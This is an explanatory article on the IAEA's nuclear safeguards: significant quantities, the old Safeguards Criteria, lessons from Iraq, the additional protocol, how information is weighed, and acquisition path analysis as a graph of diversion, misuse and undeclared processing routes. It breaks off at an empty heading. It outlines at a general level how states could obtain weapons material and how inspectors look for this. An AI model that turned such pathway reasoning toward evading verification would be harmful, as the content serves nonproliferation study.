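# The IAEA State-Level Concept and Acquisition Path Analysis

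## What nuclear inspectors look for, and why fixed inspection lists were not enough

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that countries use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors visit reactors, fuel factories and research laboratories, count and measure the material there, and compare the results with the accounts the government has submitted. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

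From the late 1980s the IAEA used a standard list for each type of facility to decide what to inspect and how often. It has since been moving to a method that begins with the country. The agency considers how a state could use the plants and skills it has to get material for a bomb, and where an inspector would notice. The IAEA calls the general idea the State-level concept, and its central technique is acquisition path analysis.

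The promises that inspectors verify come mostly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Five countries count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and, according to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities.

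### Two materials and a unit of account

A nuclear weapon needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, with only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers want. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Recovering it requires chemically separating it from the irradiated fuel, which is dangerously radioactive. This step is called reprocessing. Inspectors therefore focus much of their attention on enrichment and reprocessing plants.

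The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium that a state would still have to enrich, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

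These values include an allowance for material lost in processing and differ from critical masses, so Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against the common reading of them as the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, so a state that diverted six kilograms would exceed the department's threshold but not the IAEA's. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. The choice of unit is therefore partly technical and partly a matter of what member states will pay for.

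### Three kinds of agreement

The agreement a state has signed determines what inspectors may look at. The terms "diversion" and "misuse" recur in all of these agreements. Diversion means taking declared nuclear material out of peaceful use, and misuse means running a declared facility for undeclared activity, such as irradiating extra uranium in a research reactor to make plutonium. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) contains a separate set of aims for each type of agreement.

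| Agreement | Which states | What it covers | What inspectors try to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Non-nuclear-weapon states, nearly all countries | All nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared sites; undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state |
| Item-specific agreement | Three states | Only the material, facilities and equipment under the agreement | Diversion of that material; misuse of those facilities and items |
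| Voluntary offer agreement | The five nuclear-weapon states | Material in facilities that the IAEA selects from those the state offers | Withdrawal of that material from safeguards, except as the agreement allows |

The IAEA does acquisition path analysis only for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, because only those agreements give it a mandate over all of a country's nuclear material. For the other eight states, it does a narrower diversion path analysis, limited to the material and facilities under safeguards.

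Many countries with comprehensive agreements have almost nothing to inspect. Most of these countries have a small quantities protocol, which suspends much of the routine procedure. Before 1991, the IAEA did not inspect such countries or draw any conclusions about them.

### How the Safeguards Criteria worked

Routine safeguards are a form of bookkeeping with site visits. Each facility has one or more material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves and stays. Roughly once a year the operator takes a physical inventory and the inspectors check the sum:

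material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The answer is zero if the instruments are perfect and nothing is missing. Real instruments have errors, so a plant that handles large amounts of powder or solution will rarely get exactly zero. A state could try to hide a theft within that error. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) lists this as one of the concealment methods the IAEA considered when designing its inspection approaches for each type of facility.

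IAEA staff turned those approaches into a list, the Safeguards Criteria, which set out what inspectors should do for each type of facility and category of material, how often and how thoroughly. The 1991 to 1995 version included auditing the operator's books against the state's reports, verifying inventories and transfers, applying seals and cameras, checking the facility's design and the operator's measuring equipment, and closing the material balance.

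How often depended on how quickly a state could turn the stolen material into weapon components. The timeliness goals were:

- one month for unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium;
- three months for irradiated direct-use material, such as the plutonium still locked in spent fuel;
- one year for indirect-use material, such as low-enriched or natural uranium.

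These intervals rest on pessimistic assumptions about the state. A passage of the IAEA's glossary, reproduced in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, assumes that the hidden conversion plants already exist, that the state has tested its processes, perhaps on dummy components, and that the non-nuclear parts of the device are finished, so the state lacks only the nuclear material. Each interval starts when the material disappears, and inspectors should notice the loss before the interval ends.

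How thoroughly came down to detection probabilities: 20 per cent (low), 50 per cent (medium) or 90 per cent (high), depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection, with the higher values for direct-use material. An invented example gives a feel for the difference in labour. Suppose a store holds 100 identical cans with one kilogram of plutonium in each, so that taking a significant quantity means emptying eight of them. An inspector opens n cans at random and always recognises an empty one. The chance of finding at least one of the eight is

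1 − C(92, n) / C(100, n)

where C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n cans from a. To reach 20 per cent the inspector has to open 3 cans, to reach 50 per cent 9, and to reach 90 per cent 25. High detection costs about eight times the work of low detection, in every store and at every visit, which is a good reason to think about where it is worth having.

The IAEA also used the Criteria to evaluate its own work. In its annual Safeguards Implementation Report to member states, it scored each inspection goal in two parts, one for gradual theft and one for the sudden removal of a whole significant quantity. In either case, according to Bytchkov and Carlson, the agency counted the goal as fully attained if inspectors had adequately performed all the activities listed for it.

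### What a list gives, and what it misses

Fixed inspection lists had advantages. Two countries with the same kind of reactor and the same fuel could expect the same inspections, and the IAEA did not have to form an opinion about either government. A reviewer could check the inspection records and see what was missing. The IAEA also learned from its failures. When it analysed why it had fallen short of its goals in the 1980s, it repeatedly found the same gaps, including the lack of an adequate way to verify spent fuel. That led to a device for viewing the faint Cerenkov glow that spent fuel gives off under water, which came into use between 1984 and 1986. For fresh fuel assemblies, engineers developed a detector called the neutron collar.

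According to the IAEA's 2014 document, the Criteria came from a kind of path analysis. In the 1980s, IAEA staff studied how material could leave a safeguarded facility, including material the operator had secretly produced there, and estimated how long it would take to make that material usable in a weapon. They derived aims from this analysis and activities from the aims, but wrote down only the activities. Later inspectors inherited the tasks without the reasons for them. By the agency's own account, which repeatedly uses the word "mechanistically", the work became more about completing the tasks than achieving their aims.

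The IAEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, had a motive for putting it so strongly, since it was then defending the State-level concept to member states that had objected to it in 2012. But the diagnosis fits the old scoring rule, which counted the goal as attained if inspectors did the listed work adequately. The score did not separately measure whether the work would have caught anyone.

The same omission made the list hard to adapt. For light-water reactors, the common type of power reactor, the Criteria called for inspectors to close the material balance every year. It is more efficient to do this when the operator refuels the reactor, but refuellings are normally more than twelve months apart. Bytchkov and Carlson point out that waiting for the refuelling can be sensible if the IAEA is satisfied with its coverage of the other things the state would need for a plutonium route, such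 as a way of making irradiation targets or of separating plutonium from spent fuel. That decision requires some knowledge of the rest of the country, which a list of activities for reactors does not provide.

Under the old system, the IAEA's knowledge of a country had little influence on how it applied safeguards there. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) traces this to the assumption that any state might have all the capabilities needed to make a nuclear explosive. The assumption is prudent as a worst case, and it spares the agency some awkward judgements. But it also means that the only reactor in a country with almost no chemical industry gets the same treatment as a reactor in a country with decades of reprocessing experience.

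The most serious gap was that the Criteria covered only declared facilities. To get plutonium, a state whose only nuclear facility was one reactor would have to remove spent fuel and process it, presumably in an undeclared plant. Inspectors following the Criteria would verify the spent fuel every three months, but they would not routinely look for the plant.

### Iraq, 1991

The IAEA published a statement of its findings every year, and the wording had barely changed since 1979. In the statement for 1990, the agency reported that it had detected nothing to suggest diversion or misuse, and that it considered it reasonable to conclude that the nuclear material under its safeguards had stayed in peaceful use.

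Iraq ran a clandestine nuclear weapons programme while it had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors uncovered the programme after the Gulf War, when UN Security Council Resolution 687 (1991) required Iraq to declare everything relevant to nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2020) reports that Iraq had tried to conceal uranium enrichment by electromagnetic, gas centrifuge, laser and chemical methods, as well as laboratory-scale plutonium separation. It cites an estimate that Iraq could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993 if the programme had not been discovered. In its statement for 1991, the IAEA conceded that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection", above all at sites that a state had not declared.

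Even inspectors who completed every prescribed activity at every declared Iraqi facility would have had no routine reason to visit undeclared ones. In 1991, inspectors succeeded by using evidence that the IAEA had not used in its inspections before: records of dual-use imports, intelligence from other governments, satellite images, and environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect traces of material and analysts look for signs of nuclear work.

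Specialists disagree about whether the law had kept inspectors from looking beyond declared sites. The model text for comprehensive agreements, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1971, gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to *all* nuclear material in peaceful activities. On one reading, the concentration on declared sites was merely habit. Valeri Bytchkov, whom Mayhew interviewed, thinks there was more to it than habit, because the procedures in the same text came from an older system built around individual facilities. He calls the unused right a "sleeping genie" that Iraq woke up. The text also provided for special inspections, but before 1992 the IAEA had formally invoked that power only three times, always at declared locations. Both accounts can be right, because the agency had the authority but hardly any worked-out way of using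 it.

Two more cases followed quickly. North Korea brought its agreement into force in 1992, and inspectors examining its first declaration found signs that it had reprocessed more fuel than it admitted. South Africa had built nuclear weapons before joining the treaty, and in 1991 the member states asked the IAEA to establish whether the country's declared inventory was complete. Besides checking that a declaration was accurate (correctness), the IAEA now also had to check that nothing was missing from it (completeness). In February 1992 the Board affirmed that comprehensive agreements cover undeclared material as well.

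### From Programme 93+2 to the State-level concept

At the end of 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, a review of what it would take to detect undeclared nuclear activities. Existing agreements already allowed some of the proposed measures, including environmental sampling, satellite imagery and earlier information about the design of new facilities, and the agency went ahead with these from June 1995. It wanted new legal authority for the rest, and in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a model text for granting that authority.

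A state that brings an additional protocol into force tells the IAEA about its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. It also reports the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, as well as research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors get short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site and can take environmental samples elsewhere if they think it necessary. Visits under these provisions are called complementary access. The protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had one in force on 30 June 2025.

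For a country without an additional protocol, the IAEA will conclude each year at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a country with one, it can conclude that *all* nuclear material did, after an evaluation that usually takes between four and ten years the first time. The agency first drew this "broader conclusion" for two states in 1999. It means that inspectors looked where signs of a hidden programme ought to appear and found none, which is not proof that no such programme exists.

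The broader conclusion also gave the IAEA a reason to verify some material less often. Spent fuel has to be reprocessed before it can be used to make a bomb. If the agency is confident that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant, it can check the spent fuel less frequently, because the pessimistic assumption behind the three-month interval is much harder to justify. The IAEA could therefore weigh measures under one agreement against measures under the other. It called the combination integrated safeguards, applied it first in Australia in 2001, and presented the general framework to its Board in 2002.

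This changed earlier practice only partly. The approaches the agency wrote for individual states from 2001 on reflected some features of each country, but for declared facilities they still started from a relaxed version of the Safeguards Criteria. Bytchkov and Carlson recall that even the analysis of undeclared activities followed a formal guideline. Later, that analysis would be based on the state's own acquisition paths.

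The name "State-level concept" first appeared in the IAEA's implementation report for 2004. In 2014, the IAEA defined the concept as planning and carrying out safeguards in a way that considers all of a state's nuclear activities and capabilities, within the scope of its safeguards agreement. The concept gave the IAEA no new powers, and counting and measuring declared material remained at the core of the work. But under the concept, the IAEA first sets aims for the particular country, then chooses activities that serve them.

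The IAEA revised the method between 2019 and 2024. In the current version, a team of IAEA staff called the State evaluation group gathers and evaluates information about one country. It maps the technically plausible paths to weapons material and estimates how long each would take, without judging whether the government intends to take any of them. The IAEA decides how strongly to cover each path based on its length and sensitivity, then sets targets for detecting the individual steps accordingly. The group selects inspections and other measures to meet the targets, records them in a State-level safeguards approach and turns this into an annual plan. After the activities are done, the IAEA evaluates the results and draws its annual conclusion about the country.

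## Gathering and weighing information about a whole country

Every country with a safeguards agreement has its own State evaluation group at the IAEA, even if the country has no reactor. A country officer leads the group, and the other members are safeguards staff who know the kinds of plant the country runs. The group later plans the inspections, so a mistake at this stage can affect what inspectors check.

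The IAEA first brings together what it knows about the country and checks whether the information is consistent. The information comes from the state, the agency's verification work, and outside sources such as scientific journals, satellite companies and other governments. According to the IAEA's 2014 document, outside sources supply only a small share of it.

### Reports from the state

Most of what a state sends the IAEA is accounting data. In 2014 the agency was receiving about 700,000 accounting entries a year on inventory changes, physical stocktakes and material balances, along with some 2,100 declarations under additional protocols. Staff check the entries against one another. If one country reports shipping ten cylinders of uranium and the buyer reports receiving nine, the difference has to be explained. Two countries that run a joint research project on the fuel cycle should both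 have declared it.

Staff also use records compiled for purposes other than safeguards. For example, the IAEA keeps a directory of radiotherapy centres, and some radiotherapy machines are shielded with depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment. Staff can compare the directory with the depleted uranium a state has reported. They also compare a state's reported inventory with its reports to the agency's database of nuclear trafficking and other incidents.

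Countries with small programmes provide much less information to compare. The original version of the small quantities protocol suspends even the requirement that a country submit an initial report on its nuclear material. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about countries that still have this version, which numbered 15 in 2024. When a country reports so little, the group relies more on what other countries say they have exported to it, and on public reference works about uranium mining.

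### Measurements and samples

Evaluators check the operator's measurements against the inspectors'. With enough paired measurements, they can estimate the operator's errors separately from the inspectors', which helps them tell a badly calibrated instrument from a loss of material.

Environmental samples can reveal nuclear work that is missing from a state's accounts. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Analysts then compare the particles with what computer models predict for the processes the state has declared. An enrichment plant that has only made uranium enriched to 5 per cent should not have particles enriched to 60 per cent on its walls. When a sample does not match the declaration, staff first check for their own mistakes, such as a wrong label, a laboratory error or contamination from another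 sample.

The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, share the analysis with a network of laboratories in member states. According to the IAEA's 2025 report, the network has 26 qualified laboratories, and the agency compares their results in regular exercises. Some of the laboratories are developing ways to estimate the age of a uranium particle, which would help analysts tell recent work from work that ended decades ago.

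### Open sources and satellite images

Public information includes scientific papers, patents, company websites, trade statistics and the annual reports of nuclear operators. In 1991, the year of the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA set up a unit to analyse it. Software now collects some of this material automatically, and the agency is using machine learning to make collection more efficient, but an analyst still validates the items.

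Satellite images are the part that has grown most. The table sets the IAEA's figures for 2023 beside those that Xinhua reported for 2025.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Samples collected | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |
| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |

In 2023, inspectors collected 600 environmental samples and 565 samples of nuclear material. They made slightly fewer visits in 2025 than in 2023, and collected fewer samples if the 2025 count covers both kinds, while the agency acquired nearly 60 per cent more satellite images. The agency also uses radar satellites, which can take images through cloud, and satellites that pass over the same place often. An image can show a new building behind a new fence, but rarely what people are doing inside the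 building.

In *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, Renda, Kim and colleagues went through the ways a state could get nuclear material and asked what public information would contribute to the assessment of each. They worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

| How the state gets material | What open sources can add | What limits them |
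|---|---|---|
| Mining and concentrating uranium at home | Location and quality of deposits; images of mines | Private companies may not publish their exploration data |
| Diverting declared material | Little beyond corroboration, such as checking a site's layout | The state's verified accounts are far more informative |
| Misusing a declared facility | Evidence that its engineers could modify the process or handle the material | The state may control publication; industrial staff have little reason to publish |
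| Building an undeclared facility | Research, manufacturing skills and purchases; images of suspected sites | A small enrichment or reprocessing plant may be very hard to spot, especially before it starts up |
| Importing material secretly | Trade data and signs of procurement | Buyers can use several intermediaries or clandestine networks |

Open sources matter most for detecting undeclared work, but they are also least reliable there. For a country without an additional protocol, they may be the main source of information on fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, because the state does not have to declare it. But a government that wants to hide such work can restrict what its scientists publish, put a sensitive building inside an already guarded complex, or mix suspicious purchases with legitimate ones.

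Renda and colleagues also distinguish between establishing that a state has the necessary plant, that it could build one, and that it could learn to build one. Evidence can in principle prove that a plant exists, but whether a state could build one within a few years is always partly a matter of judgement, and analysts have often judged badly. The paper cites research on US intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, in which underestimates could run to about five years even though the analysts had secret as well as public sources.

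### From a mismatch to an explanation

Suppose an analyst finds a journal article about uranium conversion experiments in a country that has declared no such work. The IAEA uses a similar case to explain its procedure. Specialists first consider whether the source is credible, whether the reported results make technical sense, and whether the experiments used nuclear material. If they decide the article is not relevant to safeguards, they take it no further. Otherwise the agency can write to the state for clarification, carry out an inspection or request complementary access. The group keeps the question open until the answer is consistent with the other information it has.

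Egypt's case was very similar. According to the Arms Control Association, a non-governmental organisation in Washington, the IAEA's investigation began with documents that current and former officials of Egypt's atomic energy authority had published. The documents pointed to undeclared nuclear activities. The agency raised the matter with Egypt in September 2004 and then carried out several inspections.

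In February 2005 the IAEA reported what Egypt had failed to declare. Goldschmidt (2009), who headed the agency's safeguards department during the investigation, lists 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Egyptian researchers had also used some of the rods in dissolution experiments and irradiated uranium and thorium targets, without declaring either activity.

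The quantities were tiny. If the tetrafluoride and the metal were natural uranium, they contained about 54 kilograms of uranium in total, roughly half a per cent of a significant quantity. The experiments were more interesting than the stock because they gave the researchers some practice in irradiating uranium, the first half of a plutonium route, and in dissolving fuel, an early step in reprocessing, the second half. Egypt attributed its failures to "differing interpretations" of its obligations and said that its nuclear activities were strictly peaceful.

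An inquiry can also stall without proof of bad faith. The IAEA investigated traces of highly enriched and low-enriched uranium in Egypt. According to its report, quoted in The Irish Times' *UN agency looks at Egyptian uranium traces*, the agency found nothing to contradict Egypt's explanation but had not yet identified where the particles came from.

The process went worse in Iran, where inspectors used complementary access in 2019 and 2020 to visit three undeclared locations and the agency found particles of processed uranium from each. The IAEA's director general has since reported that Iran repeatedly failed to answer questions about them or gave answers that were not technically credible, and that it tried to sanitise the sites.

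The IAEA has only a few specialists to work on open questions like these. Budlong Sylvester and Pilat, both at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argue in *The Evolution of Information-Driven Safeguards* (2010) that the agency should rank the questions across all countries rather than take them up when each country's annual evaluation falls due. Plutonium in a sample from a laboratory that does no plutonium work should get attention before an unfamiliar piece of analytical equipment at a site that inspectors visit regularly. They say the IAEA already does this informally, but they want a formal procedure for the less obvious cases.

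### Intelligence from other governments

The most contentious information comes from other governments. Some of it is fairly routine. In 2014, for example, the IAEA was receiving about 150 reports a year of nuclear-related purchase enquiries that suppliers had turned down. Governments also pass on information from their intelligence services.

An intelligence service chooses what to pass on to the IAEA, and its government may want a rival investigated. The document it hands over may also be forged. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that papers describing uranium deals between Iraq and Niger were not authentic. The accused state may have to answer an accusation without ever seeing the document behind it, because the supplier wants to protect its source.

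The IAEA replies that this kind of information makes up a very small part of what it uses, and that it analyzes the information before acting on any of it. Its Statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments. When the agency follows up a report, it always approaches the state concerned first. It also concedes that some of the information it received proved not to be credible when checked.

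Russian and American specialists discussed the problem in a joint project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, and a Moscow research centre. In NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), they accept that the agency may use information from governments to plan where to look, but insist that it base its conclusions on its own safeguards activities.

That rule protects fairly well against forgery when there is something physical to check. The particles found at the three Iranian locations are the agency's own evidence, whatever led inspectors there. The rule protects less well when the allegation concerns a meeting or a computer calculation, because neither leaves physical traces to sample.

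Inspectors can test the tips that governments give them, but this does little to correct for bias in which tips governments choose to share. A government may withhold a tip to protect an ally, for example. A country whose adversaries have capable intelligence services will probably face more questions than an equally suspicious country without such adversaries.

The state's access to the evidence is the least settled point. The IAEA commits itself to approaching the state, which does not necessarily mean showing it the document. One paper in the NTI volume recommends that the Secretariat describe its evidence thoroughly to the Board and be ready to defend it in open discussion. Some participants also suggested a standard protocol for receiving information from governments. More disclosure would be fairer to the accused state, but governments may share less intelligence if they expect the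 Board to debate it. That would be a loss for the agency, because such information has led it to question several states about whether their declarations were correct and complete.

### Guarding against bias

A group that has followed one country for years may also start to read each new item as confirmation of what it already believes. The IAEA tries to limit this by having people with different expertise analyse the information together, training them to do so, and giving every group the same structured methods. The group then writes up its findings in a State evaluation report. Colleagues in the division review the report and the division's director clears it, then a departmental committee and a separate quality-assurance section examine it.

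The process involves a lot of review, but all the reviewers belong to the Department of Safeguards. The IAEA's 2014 account of the process gives no figures on how often they overturn a group's judgement. Several participants in the NTI project wanted a stronger role for the agency's advisory groups, or a "safeguards auditor".

Budlong Sylvester and Pilat also propose that analysts suppose the state is running a hidden programme of a particular kind, work out what signs it would leave, and look for them. Reconciling new information with old shows whether the two are consistent, but a well-prepared cover story would be consistent too. If technical journals suggest that a country is unusually good at making large magnets, for instance, analysts could search for other signs of an enrichment method that needs them. Analysts could not test every such scenario in one year, but the two authors think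 a systematic sample over several years could cover a good share. To choose the sample, analysts first need to know which routes to weapons material are open to the country.

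## Mapping the ways a country could obtain weapons material

To find these routes, the State evaluation group maps every acquisition path it considers technically plausible for a given country. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines an acquisition path as a sequence of steps by which a state could get one significant quantity of nuclear material, in metallic form and suitable for a weapon.

The idea of mapping these routes is older than the IAEA. In 1946, a United Nations commission published what is probably one of the first diagrams of the nuclear fuel cycle, which shows that material could go "to secret weapons production" from every step. Mummah (2025) reproduces the diagram in a dissertation on simulating the fuel cycle.

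### The physical model

Evaluation groups map these paths using a common reference work, which the IAEA calls the physical model. It describes the known processes of the nuclear fuel cycle and the signs each one leaves. The agency drafted it with experts from member states in the late 1990s, as part of Programme 93+2, and revised some volumes in the mid-2000s. The model has a volume for each step of the fuel cycle, and Reed and Feldman (2021) compare it to an encyclopedia in *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA*. The enrichment volume, for example, has chapters for the different forms of uranium a plant can enrich, with sections for processes such as the gas centrifuge.

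For each process, the model lists indicators, which are equipment, materials or techniques associated with it. Agency staff and consultants rate each indicator as strong, medium or weak. According to Renda and colleagues, a strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for the activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. Reed and Feldman instead describe the rating as a measure of how specific the indicator is to one process, and they want the IAEA to add a separate rating for how necessary it is.

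The difference affects what an analyst can conclude from an indicator's absence. If a medium indicator is necessary, its absence rules the process out. But manufacturers can make centrifuge rotors from more than one material, so a country that has never bought one of those materials could still be making rotors from another. Reed and Feldman also want a rating for an item's relevance to nuclear work in general. Uranium hexafluoride, the compound that goes into centrifuges, appears in several processes, so finding it does little to show which one a state is running, but an inspector would still very much want to know where it came from.

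The main benefit of the physical model for path analysis is consistency. Reed and Feldman point out that without the model, each group might invent its own way of describing the fuel cycle.

### Points and links

The map is a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points joined by links. Listner, Canty and colleagues derive a version from the physical model in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. In this version, each point is a form of material, such as natural uranium or separated plutonium, and each link is a process. The links have a direction, and a path follows them from a point called "Origin" to weapons-usable material.

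They use four kinds of link:

- **Diversion** of material from a declared facility
- **Misuse** of a declared facility
- **Undeclared import** of material from abroad
- **Processing in an undeclared facility**, a plant that the state has not reported to the IAEA

A state can obtain material through diversion or import, and can bring it closer to a weapons-usable form by misusing declared facilities or operating secret ones. Several links can join the same two points on the map. For example, a state could irradiate uranium by misusing a declared reactor or by building a secret one, and each option needs its own link.

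Jeong and Lee, in *Comparative Analysis of Acquisition/Diversion Path Analysis Methodologies for Safeguards-by-Design Implementation*, list a fifth kind of step in the IAEA's analysis: producing uranium or thorium at home that is not yet pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Treating this step separately is useful because most safeguards procedures begin only when material reaches that purity. Before then, inspectors have no running account that could reveal a diversion.

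Analysts can also draw the graph with facilities as the points and transfers of material as the links, as Mummah and Wilson (2020) do in *Integrating Acquisition Pathway Analysis Into The Cyclus Fuel Cycle Simulator*. This layout suits a simulator that tracks trade between plants. For safeguards, a map of material forms has the advantage that an analyst can include a hidden process without first deciding where the hidden plant would be.

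### Fitting the map to a country

A country's declared facilities determine which diversion and misuse links belong on its map. Listner and colleagues remove every link for misusing an enrichment plant if the country doesn't have one. A country without a reactor has no declared spent fuel to divert.

The link for enriching uranium in an undeclared facility stays on every country's map. A state's declaration cannot justify removing it, because the IAEA has to find out whether that declaration is complete. Links for undeclared imports stay for the same reason. A map of Iraq in 1990 that showed only declared facilities would have left out the enrichment work inspectors found a year later.

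A country may not be able to complete every path. One with little industry, for example, may need many years to build an enrichment plant, and the group considers this when it decides whether the whole path is plausible.

### A worked example

The IAEA's 2014 document describes a path for an imaginary state that has declared a research reactor and a conversion plant, which changes uranium from one chemical form to another. The state diverts uranium from the plant, secretly makes it into targets, irradiates the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and then separates the plutonium.

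The agency turns each step into a technical objective:

| Step | Kind of link | Technical objective |
|---|---|---|
| Take declared uranium from the conversion plant | Diversion | Detect the diversion of declared uranium |
| Make the uranium into targets | Processing in an undeclared facility | Detect undeclared target manufacture |
| Irradiate the targets in the research reactor | Misuse | Detect misuse of the reactor to irradiate undeclared targets |
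| Separate the plutonium from the targets | Processing in an undeclared facility | Detect undeclared reprocessing |

Together, the four objectives serve all three general aims for a state with a comprehensive agreement. Only two of the steps happen at places that inspectors following the Safeguards Criteria would routinely have visited. Under the 2022 definition, the path would also need a fifth step, converting the separated plutonium to metal.

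The same state has other paths as well. Suppose, as a simplification, that it could get the uranium in three ways (diversion, import or secret production at home) and irradiate the targets in two (in the declared reactor or a secret one), and that there is only one way to carry out each of the other three steps. The map then has 3 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 links, and the number of paths is

3 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6

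Now suppose the state opens a declared laboratory with hot cells, shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material by remote control. Misusing the laboratory becomes a second way to separate plutonium. Adding this one link to the map doubles the number of paths to 12.

Real maps have many more forks, so Listner and colleagues use software to list the paths. The software uses depth-first search, a standard method. It follows links forward from the origin until it reaches weapons material, records the path, then goes back to the last fork and tries the next link. The inspectors' task grows more slowly than the number of paths, because technical objectives are set for steps, and many paths can share a step. The new laboratory adds six paths but only one new objective, to detect undeclared reprocessing there. An objective that covers a step on many paths is also more valuable, and the IAEA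 considers this when it sets priorities.

### When the agreement covers only some facilities

The 2014 document also gives examples of the narrower diversion path analysis. At a research reactor under an item-specific agreement, the state could divert fresh fuel, fuel from the core or spent fuel, or it could irradiate undeclared targets to make plutonium. For an enrichment plant in a nuclear-weapon state, the agency considers the removal of uranium from the natural uranium feed, the low-enriched product, the depleted leftovers and the enrichment process itself.

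Here the analysts treat irradiating targets as a whole path, although it is only one step in the acquisition path above. They examine how the state might hide the removal of material from the facility, but not who made the targets or where the state would reprocess them. IAEA staff did something similar in the 1980s when they developed the Safeguards Criteria. A full map of ways to obtain weapons material would have little purpose for a nuclear-weapon state, which already has weapons.

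### Why the map leaves out weapon building and intentions

An acquisition path ends when a state has the metal for a weapon. Listner and colleagues note that weapon building could in principle be added to the graph as further links, but they follow the IAEA's definition and leave it out. Comprehensive agreements concern nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and sample. The choice is also cautious, because it treats a state with enough metal as if it faced no further obstacle to a weapon. A state that does not know how to design a weapon therefore gets the same map as an otherwise identical state with a finished design.

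The group also does not judge whether the government wants a weapon, though analysts could. According to Jeong and Lee, analysts in another IAEA project, which assesses future nuclear energy systems, begin with threat scenarios that cover a state's motivations as well as its capabilities.

There are good reasons to leave motives out when planning inspections. A new government can change a country's intentions much faster than it can build a reprocessing plant. And if analysts removed the paths a government seemed unlikely to choose, inspectors would watch those paths least. Similarly, Listner and colleagues keep technically unattractive paths on their list because a state that expects inspectors on the easiest path may do better on a harder one. The disadvantage is that the IAEA has to plan for capable countries that hardly anyone suspects.

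### What counts as technically plausible

Renda and colleagues distinguish feasible paths from plausible ones. A path is feasible if the technology exists, whatever the country's abilities. Under the IAEA's guidance at the time, it was technically plausible if the country could acquire at least one significant quantity of weapons-usable material within five years. The group starts with the declared facilities, adds the processes needed to complete each path, and removes paths that would take too long.

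This is somewhat circular, because the group needs a rough idea of how long a path would take before it has assessed the steps in detail. The published evidence can also conflict. Renda and colleagues quote one claim that all enrichment methods require sophisticated technology in large, expensive facilities, and another that a country with few technical skills and little industry could enrich uranium for weapons in a small centrifuge plant. An analyst would remove secret enrichment from the maps of many countries or keep it on most of them, depending on which claim they believed.

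The five-year limit is also about as long as the worst errors in the US intelligence estimates that Renda and colleagues cite. A capability that analysts place five years away may therefore already exist, and the state may already be following a path they removed as implausible.

The IAEA has since tried to make these judgements more uniform. According to its 2025 report, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model undeclared facility with standard processing times. They also helped specify the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run one. Evaluation groups can now compare each country with the same description. The revised procedure has a category for paths of five years or more, which suggests that the agency no longer discards all such paths.

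A common standard should stop two groups from treating similar countries differently just because their analysts read different studies. But a mistake in the standard affects every country's map.

### What a map can miss

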